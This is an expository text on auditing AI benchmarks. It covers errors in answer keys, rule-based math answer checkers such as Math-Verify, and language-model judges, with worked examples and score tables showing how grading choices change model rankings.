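The method raised few false alarms but missed many errors. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 of the answer keys for these questions. All 12 models disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases, so an auditor relying on unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 51, or 60%. A looser rule, such as requiring only eight of the 12 models to disagree, would catch more wrong keys but also send more correct ones to the experts.

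The overlap between two separate searches makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. MMLU-Redux found 85 wrong keys and the search for unanimous disagreement found 63, with 34 in common, for a total of 114. If both searches covered all the questions and were independent, the estimated number of wrong keys is 85 × 63/34, or about 158, which leaves about 44 undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both methods are more likely to find obvious mistakes, which makes their overlap larger than it would be if they were independent.

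### The bias in auditing with models

Auditors who check only the problems where a model's answer disagrees with the key will find wrong keys that lower the model's score but miss those that raise it. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 problems has 50 wrong keys. A model correctly answers 770 of the 950 correctly keyed problems and 30 of the wrongly keyed ones, and its answers to the other 20 match the wrong keys. Its true accuracy is 80% (800 problems), but its reported score is 79%, because the grader accepts 770 correct answers and the 20 that match wrong keys.

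An auditor now reviews every answer that the grader rejected and corrects the 30 errors in the answer key that lowered the model's score. The reported score rises to 82%. The answer key is more accurate than before, but the score is now two points too high instead of one point too low. Errors in the model's favour had partly cancelled the errors against it, and the audit corrected only the errors against it.

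Several audits review only cases in which the grader rejected an answer, so they can show that a model deserved more points but not fewer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics doctoral students reviewed 250 questions on which the grader had rejected an answer, to decide whether the error was in the benchmark, the grading or the model's answer.

An audit can also favor the models whose answers it reviews. Suppose models A and B each correctly answer ten problems that have wrong keys, but not the same ten. If the auditor reviews only A's rejected answers, ten more of A's answers are marked correct and none of B's are. On a test of 1,000 problems, this raises A's score by one percentage point relative to B's, even though the wrong keys hurt both models equally. An auditor can avoid this by reviewing the rejected answers of every model in the comparison.

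Models can also make a wrong key look well supported, because an auditor who treats a model's agreement with the key as confirmation will miss any error the two share. Adding more models of the same kind helps little, since they may have learned the same mistake from the same source.

### Checking undisputed problems

To find errors in the models' favour, an auditor has to check some problems that nobody disputes. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, includes an audit that did this. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 612 questions on which 12 models had been tested. It saw the question, the options and the key, but not the models' answers or the reason for selecting the question. It had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, with instructions to defend the published key, then examined every flag. Of 136 initial flags, 125 survived:

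| Questions | Number audited | Flags that survived |
|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All 12 models miss | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| Random sample of those all 12 solve | 60 | 0 |

Questions that no model could answer were almost five times as likely to be faulty as those on which the leading models disagreed. Unsolved benchmark problems are therefore weak evidence of what models cannot do, as in the FrontierMath forecast. A developer who builds a hard benchmark by keeping only the problems that current models fail will collect faulty ones for the same reason. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate problems have wrong keys, and a model solves 80% of the others but never matches a wrong key. Keeping only the problems it fails leaves 190 sound ones and 50 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

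The random sample of 60 makes it less likely that wrong keys were inflating every model's score, but the sample is small. When a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/*n*, which is 5% here. In a benchmark with 700 undisputed questions, as many as 35 could still have wrong keys. An auditor would need to check about 300 questions and find no errors to lower the limit to 1%.

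The audit's other weakness, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the auditor was itself a language model. If all 12 models have learned the same false statement and it matches the key, Claude Opus 5.5 may well have learned it too. The sample needs to be checked by someone whose mistakes are unlikely to be the same as the models', which in practice means a person who works out the answers without seeing the key. FrontierMath's early second reviews used human experts and a random sample, but they probably missed most of the errors.

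### Letting experts decide

A language model asked to find errors can also flag sound work. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 supposed major errors in published astrophysics papers. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the flags for papers he knew. The first was about a claim that simulations match observations, which Torrey thought was perhaps generously worded but supported by the evidence. He found the model's proposed correction barely readable. A few cases are not enough to estimate how many of the 872 flags are wrong, but they show why an auditor should have an expert check flags before counting them as errors.

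Experts also disagree, though often about matters that don't affect the score. In the physics study, two reviewers independently classified 196 of the questions and agreed on 140, or 71%. A third reviewer settled the other 56. In 34 of those, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so both thought the model was not at fault. They disagreed about whether the model had made the error in only 22 cases, or 11% of the 196. Both reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have influenced them in the same direction. Auditors who want independent opinions can avoid this by showing the AI review only after each expert has reached a verdict.

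Of these audits, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used experts most elaborately. The researchers checked Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Outside experts separately judged each question, its final answer and its written solution. Several language models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared the results with the answer key. Internal reviewers weighed this evidence and approved 668 questions without changes.

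For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and internal experts chose between them or combined them. The corrections could not change what a question was meant to test. This process produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the experts disagreed, or because settling them would have required unusual assumptions or specialist knowledge that the team lacked. Zhai and colleagues kept these questions in a separate group, each with a note on the expertise needed to resolve it.

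One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the second model accepts the draft if both models are identical. The key's answer was less than 100%, because hardware can introduce small numerical differences. But the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Identical models have a ratio of 1, so the correct answer is 100%.

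Mathematics questions were easier to settle than those in most other subjects. Of the mathematics questions that did not pass the first stage, more than 92% had valid problem statements, but 36.8% had wrong final answers. Only about 4% of the answers remained uncertain. In physics, 30% of the statements were clearly valid, and most of the others were uncertain. In a mathematics benchmark, then, most of the errors that affect scores will be in the answer key, and experts can usually settle them by solving the problem.

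### Correcting, removing and re-scoring

How an evaluator should re-score a problem depends on where the error was. In January 2026, Epoch AI found errors in two Tier 4 problems. One was in the grading program, so Epoch AI could run the repaired program on the stored answers, and it found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch AI had to run the models again because they had answered a different question.

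It did this only for models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved the corrected problem. Only these higher-scoring models could gain from the correction, though the limit saved money and weaker models would probably have failed anyway. The test had 48 problems, so each was worth 2.1 points. GPT-5 Pro had earlier led Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, and a single correction could turn a lead of that size into a tie.

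Removing a faulty problem takes less work than correcting it, but it can raise scores too much. Suppose a model solves 80 of 90 sound problems and gets no credit on ten faulty ones, for a score of 80%. Removing the ten raises its score to 89%. If the evaluator corrects them instead and the model then solves five, its score is 85%. An evaluator who removes the faulty problems assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, so the score is too high if they were harder. In the medical audit, removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The 12 models stayed in the same order, except that one tie was broken.

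HLE-Verified shows what correction does, because Zhai and colleagues ran the same models on both versions. The last two columns cover only the questions whose statement or final answer they changed:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
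| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained about 8 to 12 points overall and about 30 to 40 points on the changed questions, and the ranking stayed the same. Comparing the two gains suggests that roughly a quarter of the questions had a change that could affect the score. Many of the 1,143 revisions concerned only the written solution, which the grader ignores.

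The errors affected some models more than others. On the changed questions, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 4.6 points before correction and trailed it by 3.6 afterwards. Its overall lead shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. If the errors had lowered both scores by the same factor, correcting them would have widened the gap. Gemini's lead may have shrunk because it had matched more of the wrong keys, but the scores alone are not enough to establish the reason. Some of the changes only repaired notation, so an answer that matched the original key was not always wrong.

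## Matching final answers by fixed rules

A correct answer key is only useful if the grader can recognise an answer that matches it. A rule-based checker finds the final answer in the model's response, puts it into standard notation, converts it into a mathematical expression, and tests whether that expression equals the key. It always gives the same response the same verdict, but it rejects correct answers written in a form its rules don't cover.

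### Following one answer through a checker

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reproduces a model's response that received no credit, even though its last sentence correctly gave the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with two sides of 7 inches as 14 + 7√2 inches. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard as a public ranking of open models.

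The checker failed at the first step, extraction. The prompt contained five worked examples showing how to end an answer: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The checker looked for that wording in each response. This model had used an ordinary sentence instead, so the checker found no answer.

Other checkers look in several places. The one in ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a simplified version of the program that evaluated Qwen2.5-Math, looks first for a boxed expression, then for the words "the answer is", and finally for the last number in the response. In the triangle response, the last number is the 2 under the root sign, so the program would extract 2. It searches the key in the same way. If the key is 14 + 7√2 without a box, the program extracts 2 from it, so it rejects a correctly boxed 14 + 7√2 and accepts a boxed 2.

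The second step, normalisation, removes differences that don't affect the meaning. LaTeX has several commands that produce the same fraction, and a model may add spaces, dollar signs or a unit. ModelScope's program deletes "inches" and a long list of other units, including "monkey" and "soldier", which appear in word problems. Deleting too much can change the answer. The program removes degree signs, which turns 45° into 45. It also removes outer brackets, so it can't distinguish the interval (1, 2), which contains every number between 1 and 2, from the set {1, 2}, which contains only 1 and 2.

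In the third step, parsing, the checker turns the text into an expression that sympy can manipulate, here the sum of 14 and the product of 7 and √2. If normalisation has left "inches" in place, the parser may treat it as six variables multiplied together. The leaderboard's old checker parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0 and couldn't parse a matrix, a union of two intervals or "100%".

In the final step, a checker compares the model's answer with the key. A checker that compares strings of characters will reject 7√2 + 14 and 7(2 + √2) if the key writes the same number in another form. A symbolic checker such as sympy subtracts one expression from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. This works for both forms, but sympy can fail on longer or less standard ones. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the example of −4*n*i and −4i*n*, where the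 key used a special LaTeX command for the imaginary unit i and the model typed an ordinary letter.

Comparing answers numerically avoids the need to simplify them. *HARDMath2* (2025), a benchmark built by students in a graduate applied mathematics course, replaces every variable with a random value between one and two and compares the results. Different formulas rarely agree at a random point, but some agree throughout the range tested. For example, this method can't distinguish *x* from |*x*|, which differ only when *x* is negative.

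Numerical checkers also allow a small difference for rounding. The perimeter is about 23.8995, so a checker with a tolerance of 0.01% accepts anything from about 23.897 to 23.902, including 23.9. But the model described its answer as in "simplest radical form", and if the problem requires that form, 23.9 should earn no credit.

Symbolic comparison has a similar weakness. If a problem asks for the factors of *x*² − 2*x* + 1 and the key is (*x* − 1)², a model can repeat the original expression and be marked correct, because the two are symbolically equal. The documentation for Hugging Face's Math-Verify, which replaced the old checker, describes a safeguard against this for inequalities. If the key is an interval such as (1, 2), the checker rejects 1 < *x* < 2 by default, because a model could otherwise copy out the inequality it was supposed to solve. The safeguard also rejects correct solutions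 written as inequalities.

### Repairing the Open LLM Leaderboard

The mathematics test on Hugging Face's leaderboard used the same 1,324 MATH problems as Epoch AI's MATH Level 5. Users had reported that Qwen models scored far below their developers' published results. In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the old answer checker with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard.

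Math-Verify tries a series of search patterns, from the most specific to the most general, instead of relying on one closing sentence. It keeps the first match it can convert into a sympy expression. It also handles comparisons that the old checker got wrong. The old checker treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers, did the same with *k* = 1 and 1, and couldn't compare sets or matrices.

The new checker marked an average of 61 more problems correct per model, a rise of 4.66 percentage points. Algebra scores rose by 8.27 points, probably because many algebra answers are sets or matrices, and a few models gained almost 90 points on one algebra section. Qwen models' scores more than doubled and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, so the old checker must have rejected more than half of the answers from these models that the new one accepts. DeepSeek models usually put their answers in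 a box, which the old checker didn't search.

The repair also changed the ranking, because the old checker had wrongly rejected correct answers from some model families much more often than from others. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places in mathematics, followed almost entirely by models derived from Qwen. On the overall leaderboard, which combined several tests, the first four places stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

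Math-Verify's documentation reports MATH scores of 8.0% with the leaderboard's type of checker, 12.9% with Qwen's and 13.3% with Math-Verify. Higher scores don't prove that a checker is more accurate, since one that accepted every answer would score 100%. The list of rejected answers, such as 14 + 7√2, is better evidence for the repair because anyone can check it.

### One set of responses, three scores

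*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), published in May 2026, began with two checkers that differed by about 20 points on the same MATH-500 responses. The researchers had generated eight responses per problem with each of two Qwen3 models, asking for the answer on a last line beginning "Answer:". Qwen3 models tend to put their answers in a box whatever the prompt says. To find the source of the gap, the researchers scored the responses with three checkers:

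| Where the checker looks | How it compares | 8B, MATH-500 | 14B, MATH-500 | 8B, AIME 2024 | 14B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" only | Strings | 18.55% | 35.05% | 5.00% | 2.08% |
| "Answer:", then the box | Strings | 78.15% | 71.73% | 73.33% | 76.67% |
| Math-Verify's own search | Symbolic | 96.35% | 94.53% | 75.83% | 80.00% |

The original 20-point disagreement was between the second and third checkers. On MATH-500, the 8B model scored 59.6 points higher under the second checker, which also looked in the box, than under the first. The third checker, Math-Verify, added another 18.2 points. The answers that only Math-Verify accepted included 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8. The models' ranking on MATH-500 also depended on the checker. The 14B model led by 16.5 points under the first checker and trailed by 6.4 under the second.

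The researchers attribute the 59.6 points to extraction and the 18.2 to equivalence. Some of the 18.2 points may also come from extraction, because Math-Verify uses its own search and may have found answers that the second checker missed. The AIME results still support the general explanation. AIME answers are whole numbers, which leave little room for differences in notation, and Math-Verify added only 2.5 and 3.3 points over the second checker there, while extraction mattered as much as before.

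The choice of extraction method usually matters less than this. Gupta and Joshi cite a shift of up to 10 points on MATH. The gap was larger here because the prompt specified one format and the models had learned another.

### Testing checkers with rewritten keys

Measuring a checker's errors normally requires someone to mark answers by hand. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by starting from the key. Xin took 4,990 stored answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a space or writing a fraction with a different LaTeX command. If a checker rejects one of these rewrites, it has certainly made an error. The audit, from September 2026, covered four checkers:

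| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Share of failures due to spaces and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 50.3% |
| String, numerical and symbolic tests in turn | 87.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 74.1% |

Most of Math-Verify's failures had little to do with mathematics. Both configurations accepted the LaTeX code for ½ but rejected the same code when it ended with a full stop or a line break. The two configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites, so an evaluator needs to state which one they used for others to reproduce the score.

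The table shouldn't be read as a ranking of the checkers, because Xin counted only the kinds of rewrite that each one is supposed to handle. The string normaliser rejected every set and unreduced fraction, but these didn't count against it, which is partly why it came first. The rewrites also don't reflect how often models use each form, so an acceptance rate of 53.8% doesn't mean that a model would have 46% of its correct answers marked wrong.

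The second checker never rejected a rewrite it could process. It failed only by crashing or otherwise returning no verdict. An evaluator can send those answers to a person or another program, whereas a mistaken rejection looks the same as a correct one.

Xin also made changes that turned correct answers into wrong ones. When the change was to add or subtract one, three of the checkers rejected every altered answer. The fourth, which applies string, numerical and symbolic tests in turn, rejected all 1,081 altered answers with keys below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with keys of 10,000 or more. Its numerical test allows a difference of 0.01% of the answer, so the permitted error grows with the size of the key:

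| Key | Difference allowed | Answer that is off by one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | Rejected |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | Rejected |
| 10,000 | 1 | Accepted |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Accepted |

This rule would accept any number within about 28 million of 281718171540, the answer to the FrontierMath problem with a mistake in its statement. Off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems, and the answers to those problems can be large enough for the rule to accept such mistakes. ModelScope's program has the same tolerance. To allow for percentages, it also accepts numbers 100 times larger or smaller than the key, so an answer of 5 matches a key of 500. An evaluator can prevent both errors by comparing whole numbers exactly and allowing a tolerance only for decimals.

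### How often checkers reject correct answers

Real responses give a better idea of how much these faults matter. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on models' answers to problems from four datasets. GPT-4o decided which answers matched the key, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. Huang and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. The false rejection rate is one minus recall. These are the rates for answers by one of the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

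| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl, mainly string matching | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% |

Precision was 99% or higher throughout, meaning that almost all the answers the checkers accepted were correct. This is compatible with Xin's off-by-one result, because models' wrong answers rarely fall within 0.01% of the key. The correct answers that the checkers rejected included 45° where the key was π/4, and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24 where the key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from *n*.

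Math-Verify also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems: only the stronger models can solve them, and the checkers often misjudge the answers. This pattern would make a new model's improvement look smaller than it is. The three checkers did much worse outside mathematics, rejecting between 42% and 65% of correct answers on a dataset of general-science questions.

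In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for correct answers among those rejected by a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and collected 226,000 boxed answers that the checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the language models on only one. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

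The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, whereas a false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that were rejected. That rate can be estimated from the total of about a million responses, four for each of 250,000 problems. If Prime Verifier accepted nearly all the responses it didn't reject, and was right to do so, it rejected 87,000 of about 860,000 correct answers, or roughly 10%. This is close to the rates that Huang and colleagues found and to the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi cite for MATH-500.

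### Gains that come from a change of format

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so a model can gain points just by writing its answers in a form the checker recognises.

In an example from *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly, which cut its average MATH-500 response from about 4,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,050. After training, the model also used simpler notation and more often followed the instruction to write "Answer:". Its score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the strictest checker but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify.

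Most of that fall was also due to format. The trained model gave some answers only after "Answer:", and Math-Verify's search missed them if they were words or formulas without LaTeX markers. The researchers added a second search for these answers, which recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses and raised the score to about 96.2%. The same search raised the original model's score by at most 0.73 points. The training had therefore changed the model's accuracy by less than a point, but an evaluator could have reported a gain of 66 points or a loss of three.

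### Choosing a format and a checker

Evaluators can reduce these errors by requiring a strict format, using more than one parser or setting problems with whole-number answers.

A strict format is simple to check and leaves little doubt about which answer the model meant, but the score then also measures how well the model follows the formatting instruction. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models in two ways. One asked for a boxed answer. The other asked for an "Answer:" line, and the checker looked only there. MATH-500 scores were 20 to 42 points lower with the "Answer:" line. In 18.1% of all its responses, the smallest model put a correct answer in a box, where the checker didn't look. The largest model did so in 2.7%.

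Those lost answers explain only part of the drop, and Sang and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar instruction also made the models reason less well. They may be right, but the two tests also compared answers differently. The "Answer:" test required an exact string match, and the later results show that this alone can lower scores on MATH-500 by about 20 points. When the researchers gave no formatting instruction, the models still boxed their answers and scored within about two points of their results on the boxed test. The safest format is therefore one that the models already use, though this may differ between developers' models.

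A grader that runs several parsers and accepts an answer if any of them does can recover many correct answers that a single parser would miss, but it also accepts every wrong answer that any of the parsers accepts. If the parsers look in different places, a response can give two answers, such as 11 in the box and 12 after "Answer:", and get credit if either is correct. An evaluator can prevent this by rejecting any response whose answers conflict.

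Integer answers remove most problems of notation. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a system for training language models, describes using a language model to rewrite questions so that each had an integer answer. If the original answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, the new question asked for *a* + *b* + *c*. The triangle problem could similarly state that the perimeter has the form *a* + *b*√*c* and ask for *a* + *b* + *c*, which is 14 + 7 + 2 = 23.

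The rewritten question has to specify that *c* has no square factor. Otherwise, since 7√2 equals √98, a model could write the perimeter as 14 + 1√98 and answer 113. The sum also hides some mistakes, because a model that wrongly finds 12 + 9√2 will still give the correct answer, 23. Many answers, such as functions or sets, are hard to reduce to one number. Integer answers don't solve the extraction problem either, as the 5.00% score on AIME shows.

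Xin and *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* both recommend publishing the checker's name, version and extraction settings with the score, whichever method an evaluator chooses. Fixed rules need more maintenance as answers become more complicated. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that MathArena's sympy-based checker needed more and more manual intervention as the problems got harder, and in August 2026 MathArena replaced it with a language model.

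## Using a language model to compare answers

A model judge reads a problem, the stored answer and a model's response, then finds the final answer in the response and decides whether it means the same as the stored one. It doesn't have to solve the problem. Evaluators use model judges when correct answers can take too many forms to write rules for.

Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024) give a typical example in *U-MATH*, a benchmark of 1,100 university-level problems. The position of a particle at time *t* is 2*t*³ − 3*t*² − 12*t* + 8, and the model has to find its velocity, its acceleration, and the times when it speeds up and slows down. The correct answer consists of two formulas and three time intervals, which could appear in a table, a list or a paragraph. A rule-based checker would need rules for every layout, while a model judge needs only the answer key and an instruction to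 compare the response with it. The judge still has to catch errors in the intervals, because models often leave out the condition that time can't be negative and answer that the particle speeds up between −1 and ½ instead of between 0 and ½.

### Testing judges that have the key

In December 2024, Chernyshev and colleagues also released μ-MATH, an early test of the judges. They chose 271 of their problems whose answers were hard to mark and collected four models' solutions to each, 1,084 in total. People and a program that tests formal equivalence established which solutions were correct. The best judge had a macro-F1 score of 80%, where perfect marking scores 100% and guessing at random scores about 50%. This score averages a judge's performance on correct and on wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. The judges and solutions came from 2024 models,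 so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, tested judges on 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response. At least two people marked every response. About half of the test is mathematics, and the rest is logical and general reasoning. The table shows how often three graders gave the right verdict:

| Type of answer | Math-Verify (rules) | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B |
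|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 83.6% | 94.8% | 97.6% |
| Expression | 72.0% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Multiple choice | 19.4% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| Words | 8.6% | 90.8% | 92.6% |

A grader that rejected everything would score 50% on this test, so Math-Verify's 8.6% probably means that it often returned no usable verdict, which counted as an error. It was built for mathematical notation, and its rules don't apply to the kinds of answers in the last two rows. Numbers and expressions are a fairer comparison, and the two judges did clearly better there too. Small judges did not, and Llama-3.2-3B judged only 61% of all responses correctly.

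Yan and colleagues then built a harder test. Five judges marked about 1.45 million responses, and people re-marked 2,000 of those on which the judges had split three to two. Dropping unsuitable examples left 1,000 responses. GPT-4o had the best score, 72.6%, which is only slightly above the 70.9% a grader would get by rejecting every response, since 709 of the 1,000 were wrong. The researchers attribute the surplus of wrong responses to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. Because the set contains only disputed responses, its error rates don't apply to ordinary marking.

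The MATH-500 judge mentioned earlier, which Gupta and Joshi cite, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so it was much less accurate than the best judges on VerifyBench. If a model solved half the problems, about 29% of the answers this judge accepted would be wrong. Some judges also accept replies with no mathematical content. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions, was stricter. In another study, it accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that study were artificial, which may have made them easier to spot. Error rates vary so much between judges that an evaluator has to measure them for each judge used.

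### Two judges and five models

Ballon and colleagues showed in January 2026 how much the choice of judge can matter. Five models answered the 4,181 problems in Omni-MATH-2 that suit final-answer grading, and two judges marked the same responses. One was Omni-Judge, the inexpensive model trained for the original benchmark. The other was GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which received marking instructions adapted from Humanity's Last Exam. The last three columns show Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points:

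| Model | GPT-5 mini | Omni-Judge | Difference, all problems | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.93% | 83.43% | −6.50 | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.87% | 86.99% | +0.12 | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.53% | 83.47% | −1.06 | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.95% | 77.45% | −5.50 | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.29% | 74.93% | −4.36 | −2.5 | −6.7 |

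With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Gemini 3 Pro came first by three points. With Omni-Judge, Kimi K2 Thinking came first and Gemini fell to third, 3.6 points behind Kimi and almost level with GPT-5.

The judges differed more on harder problems. On the easiest quarter, Omni-Judge scored every model slightly lower than GPT-5 mini did. On the hardest quarter, it scored three models 7 to 12 points lower and the other two higher. Switching judges therefore changed Gemini's score relative to Kimi's on those problems by almost 16 points, more than most of the differences between models that benchmarks are used to detect.

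The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%, but its two scores are only about one point apart because the disagreements largely cancelled out. The totals imply that GPT-5 mini alone accepted roughly 191 of these answers and Omni-Judge alone accepted roughly 147.

Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 disputed answers to find out which judge was wrong. In 14 cases, the problem or the answer key was faulty. In 84 of the other 86, they could tell which judge was wrong, and it was Omni-Judge in 81 (96.4%) and GPT-5 mini in three. Omni-Judge's usual mistake was misjudging whether two answers were equivalent. It extracted the wrong answer in only two of the 100 cases, whereas rule-based checkers can lose most of their accuracy at extraction.

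The 96.4% is a share of disputed answers, not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. If the sample is representative, Omni-Judge misjudged about 7% of GPT-5's answers, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake. That makes it too inaccurate to settle the order of the top three models, but it put DeepSeek and Claude in the same two bottom places as GPT-5 mini did, so Ballon and colleagues go too far in concluding that it can't differentiate between the models' abilities.

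Replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini raised GPT-5's score by 1.1 points and Gemini's by 6.5. There is no sign here that GPT-5 mini favours GPT-5, although the same company developed both.

### When comparing answers takes a proof

One of the disputed answers shows how much mathematics a comparison can require. The problem is to arrange the numbers from 1 to *n* in some order, pair them in turn with the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, and add up the smaller number in each pair. The question is how small the total can be. The smallest total comes from putting the numbers in descending order, and the key leaves it as an unsimplified sum:

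min(*n*, 1) + min(*n* − 1, 3) + min(*n* − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2*n* − 1)

GPT-5 gave *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For *n* = 4, the answer key takes the smaller number from each of the pairs (4, 1), (3, 3), (2, 5) and (1, 7), and 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7. GPT-5's formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to the same number.

To prove that the formulas agree for every *n*, which one matching value can't show, let *k* be (*n* + 2)/3, rounded up. Before position *k*, the odd number is the smaller of the pair, and from position *k* onwards the descending number is smaller or equal. The total is therefore the sum of the first *k* − 1 odd numbers, which is (*k* − 1)², plus the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − *k* + 1, which is (*n* − *k* + 1)(*n* − *k* + 2)/2. Substituting for *k* gives GPT-5's formula whatever remainder *n* leaves when divided by 3.

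GPT-5 mini split the sum in this way and accepted the answer. Omni-Judge rejected it on the grounds that GPT-5's expression rounds up and the key's doesn't. The mathematicians, with help from several language models, confirmed that the two expressions are equal. Omni-Judge was limited to 300 tokens for its verdict, which left little room for algebra, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the judge's ability and how much from its settings.

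### What to show the judge

Both judges saw the whole response. This lets a judge find the answer wherever the model put it, and the reasoning can help with the comparison. For example, GPT-5's response split the sum at position *k*, and GPT-5 mini used the same split to check the formula. But a judge may be persuaded by a plausible solution instead of comparing its final answer with the key.

Evaluators can avoid this by extracting the final answer first and giving the judge that instead of the full response. One prompt in the study by Huang and colleagues also leaves out the question, so the judge receives only the extracted answer and the key. This takes less compute, but it brings back the extraction errors of rule-based checkers and removes information the judge may need. Without the question, a judge can't determine whether (1, 2) is a point or an interval, or whether an expression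 had to be factorised.

Judges can make mistakes even when they have the question. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected a list of correct values because it was in a different order from the key, although the order usually didn't matter. GPT-4o graded 94.8% of numerical answers correctly overall, but only 87.1% of those with several values. Judges also rejected unsimplified expressions that looked different from the key without checking whether the two were equal.

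Whatever text the judge is given, it helps to make it write down the answer it extracted before giving a verdict, as GPT-5 mini had to. A reviewer can then see whether the judge misread the response or compared the answers incorrectly.

### Whether the judge may overrule the key

The key to the problem about *mn* − 1 dividing *m*² + *n*² lists only four pairs, but GPT-5 gave a complete answer. It described how to generate all the solutions by starting with 1 and 2, or with 1 and 3, then repeatedly multiplying the last number by five and subtracting the one before it. The first sequence runs 1, 2, 9, 43 and so on, and any two neighbours are a solution. GPT-5 mini marked the answer wrong because 2 and 9 were not in the key, which Ballon and colleagues had told it to treat as correct.

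Omni-Judge accepted the same answer, but for a bad reason. It treated the two answers as having the same meaning because GPT-5's solutions included the four pairs in the answer key. The same reasoning would also justify accepting "every pair of positive integers" as an answer.

Most of the errors made by GPT-5 mini, the better judge, came from faulty problems and answer keys. It was wrong in 12 of the 100 reviewed cases, and nine of those involved such a fault. A more capable judge with the same instructions would have made most of these mistakes too.

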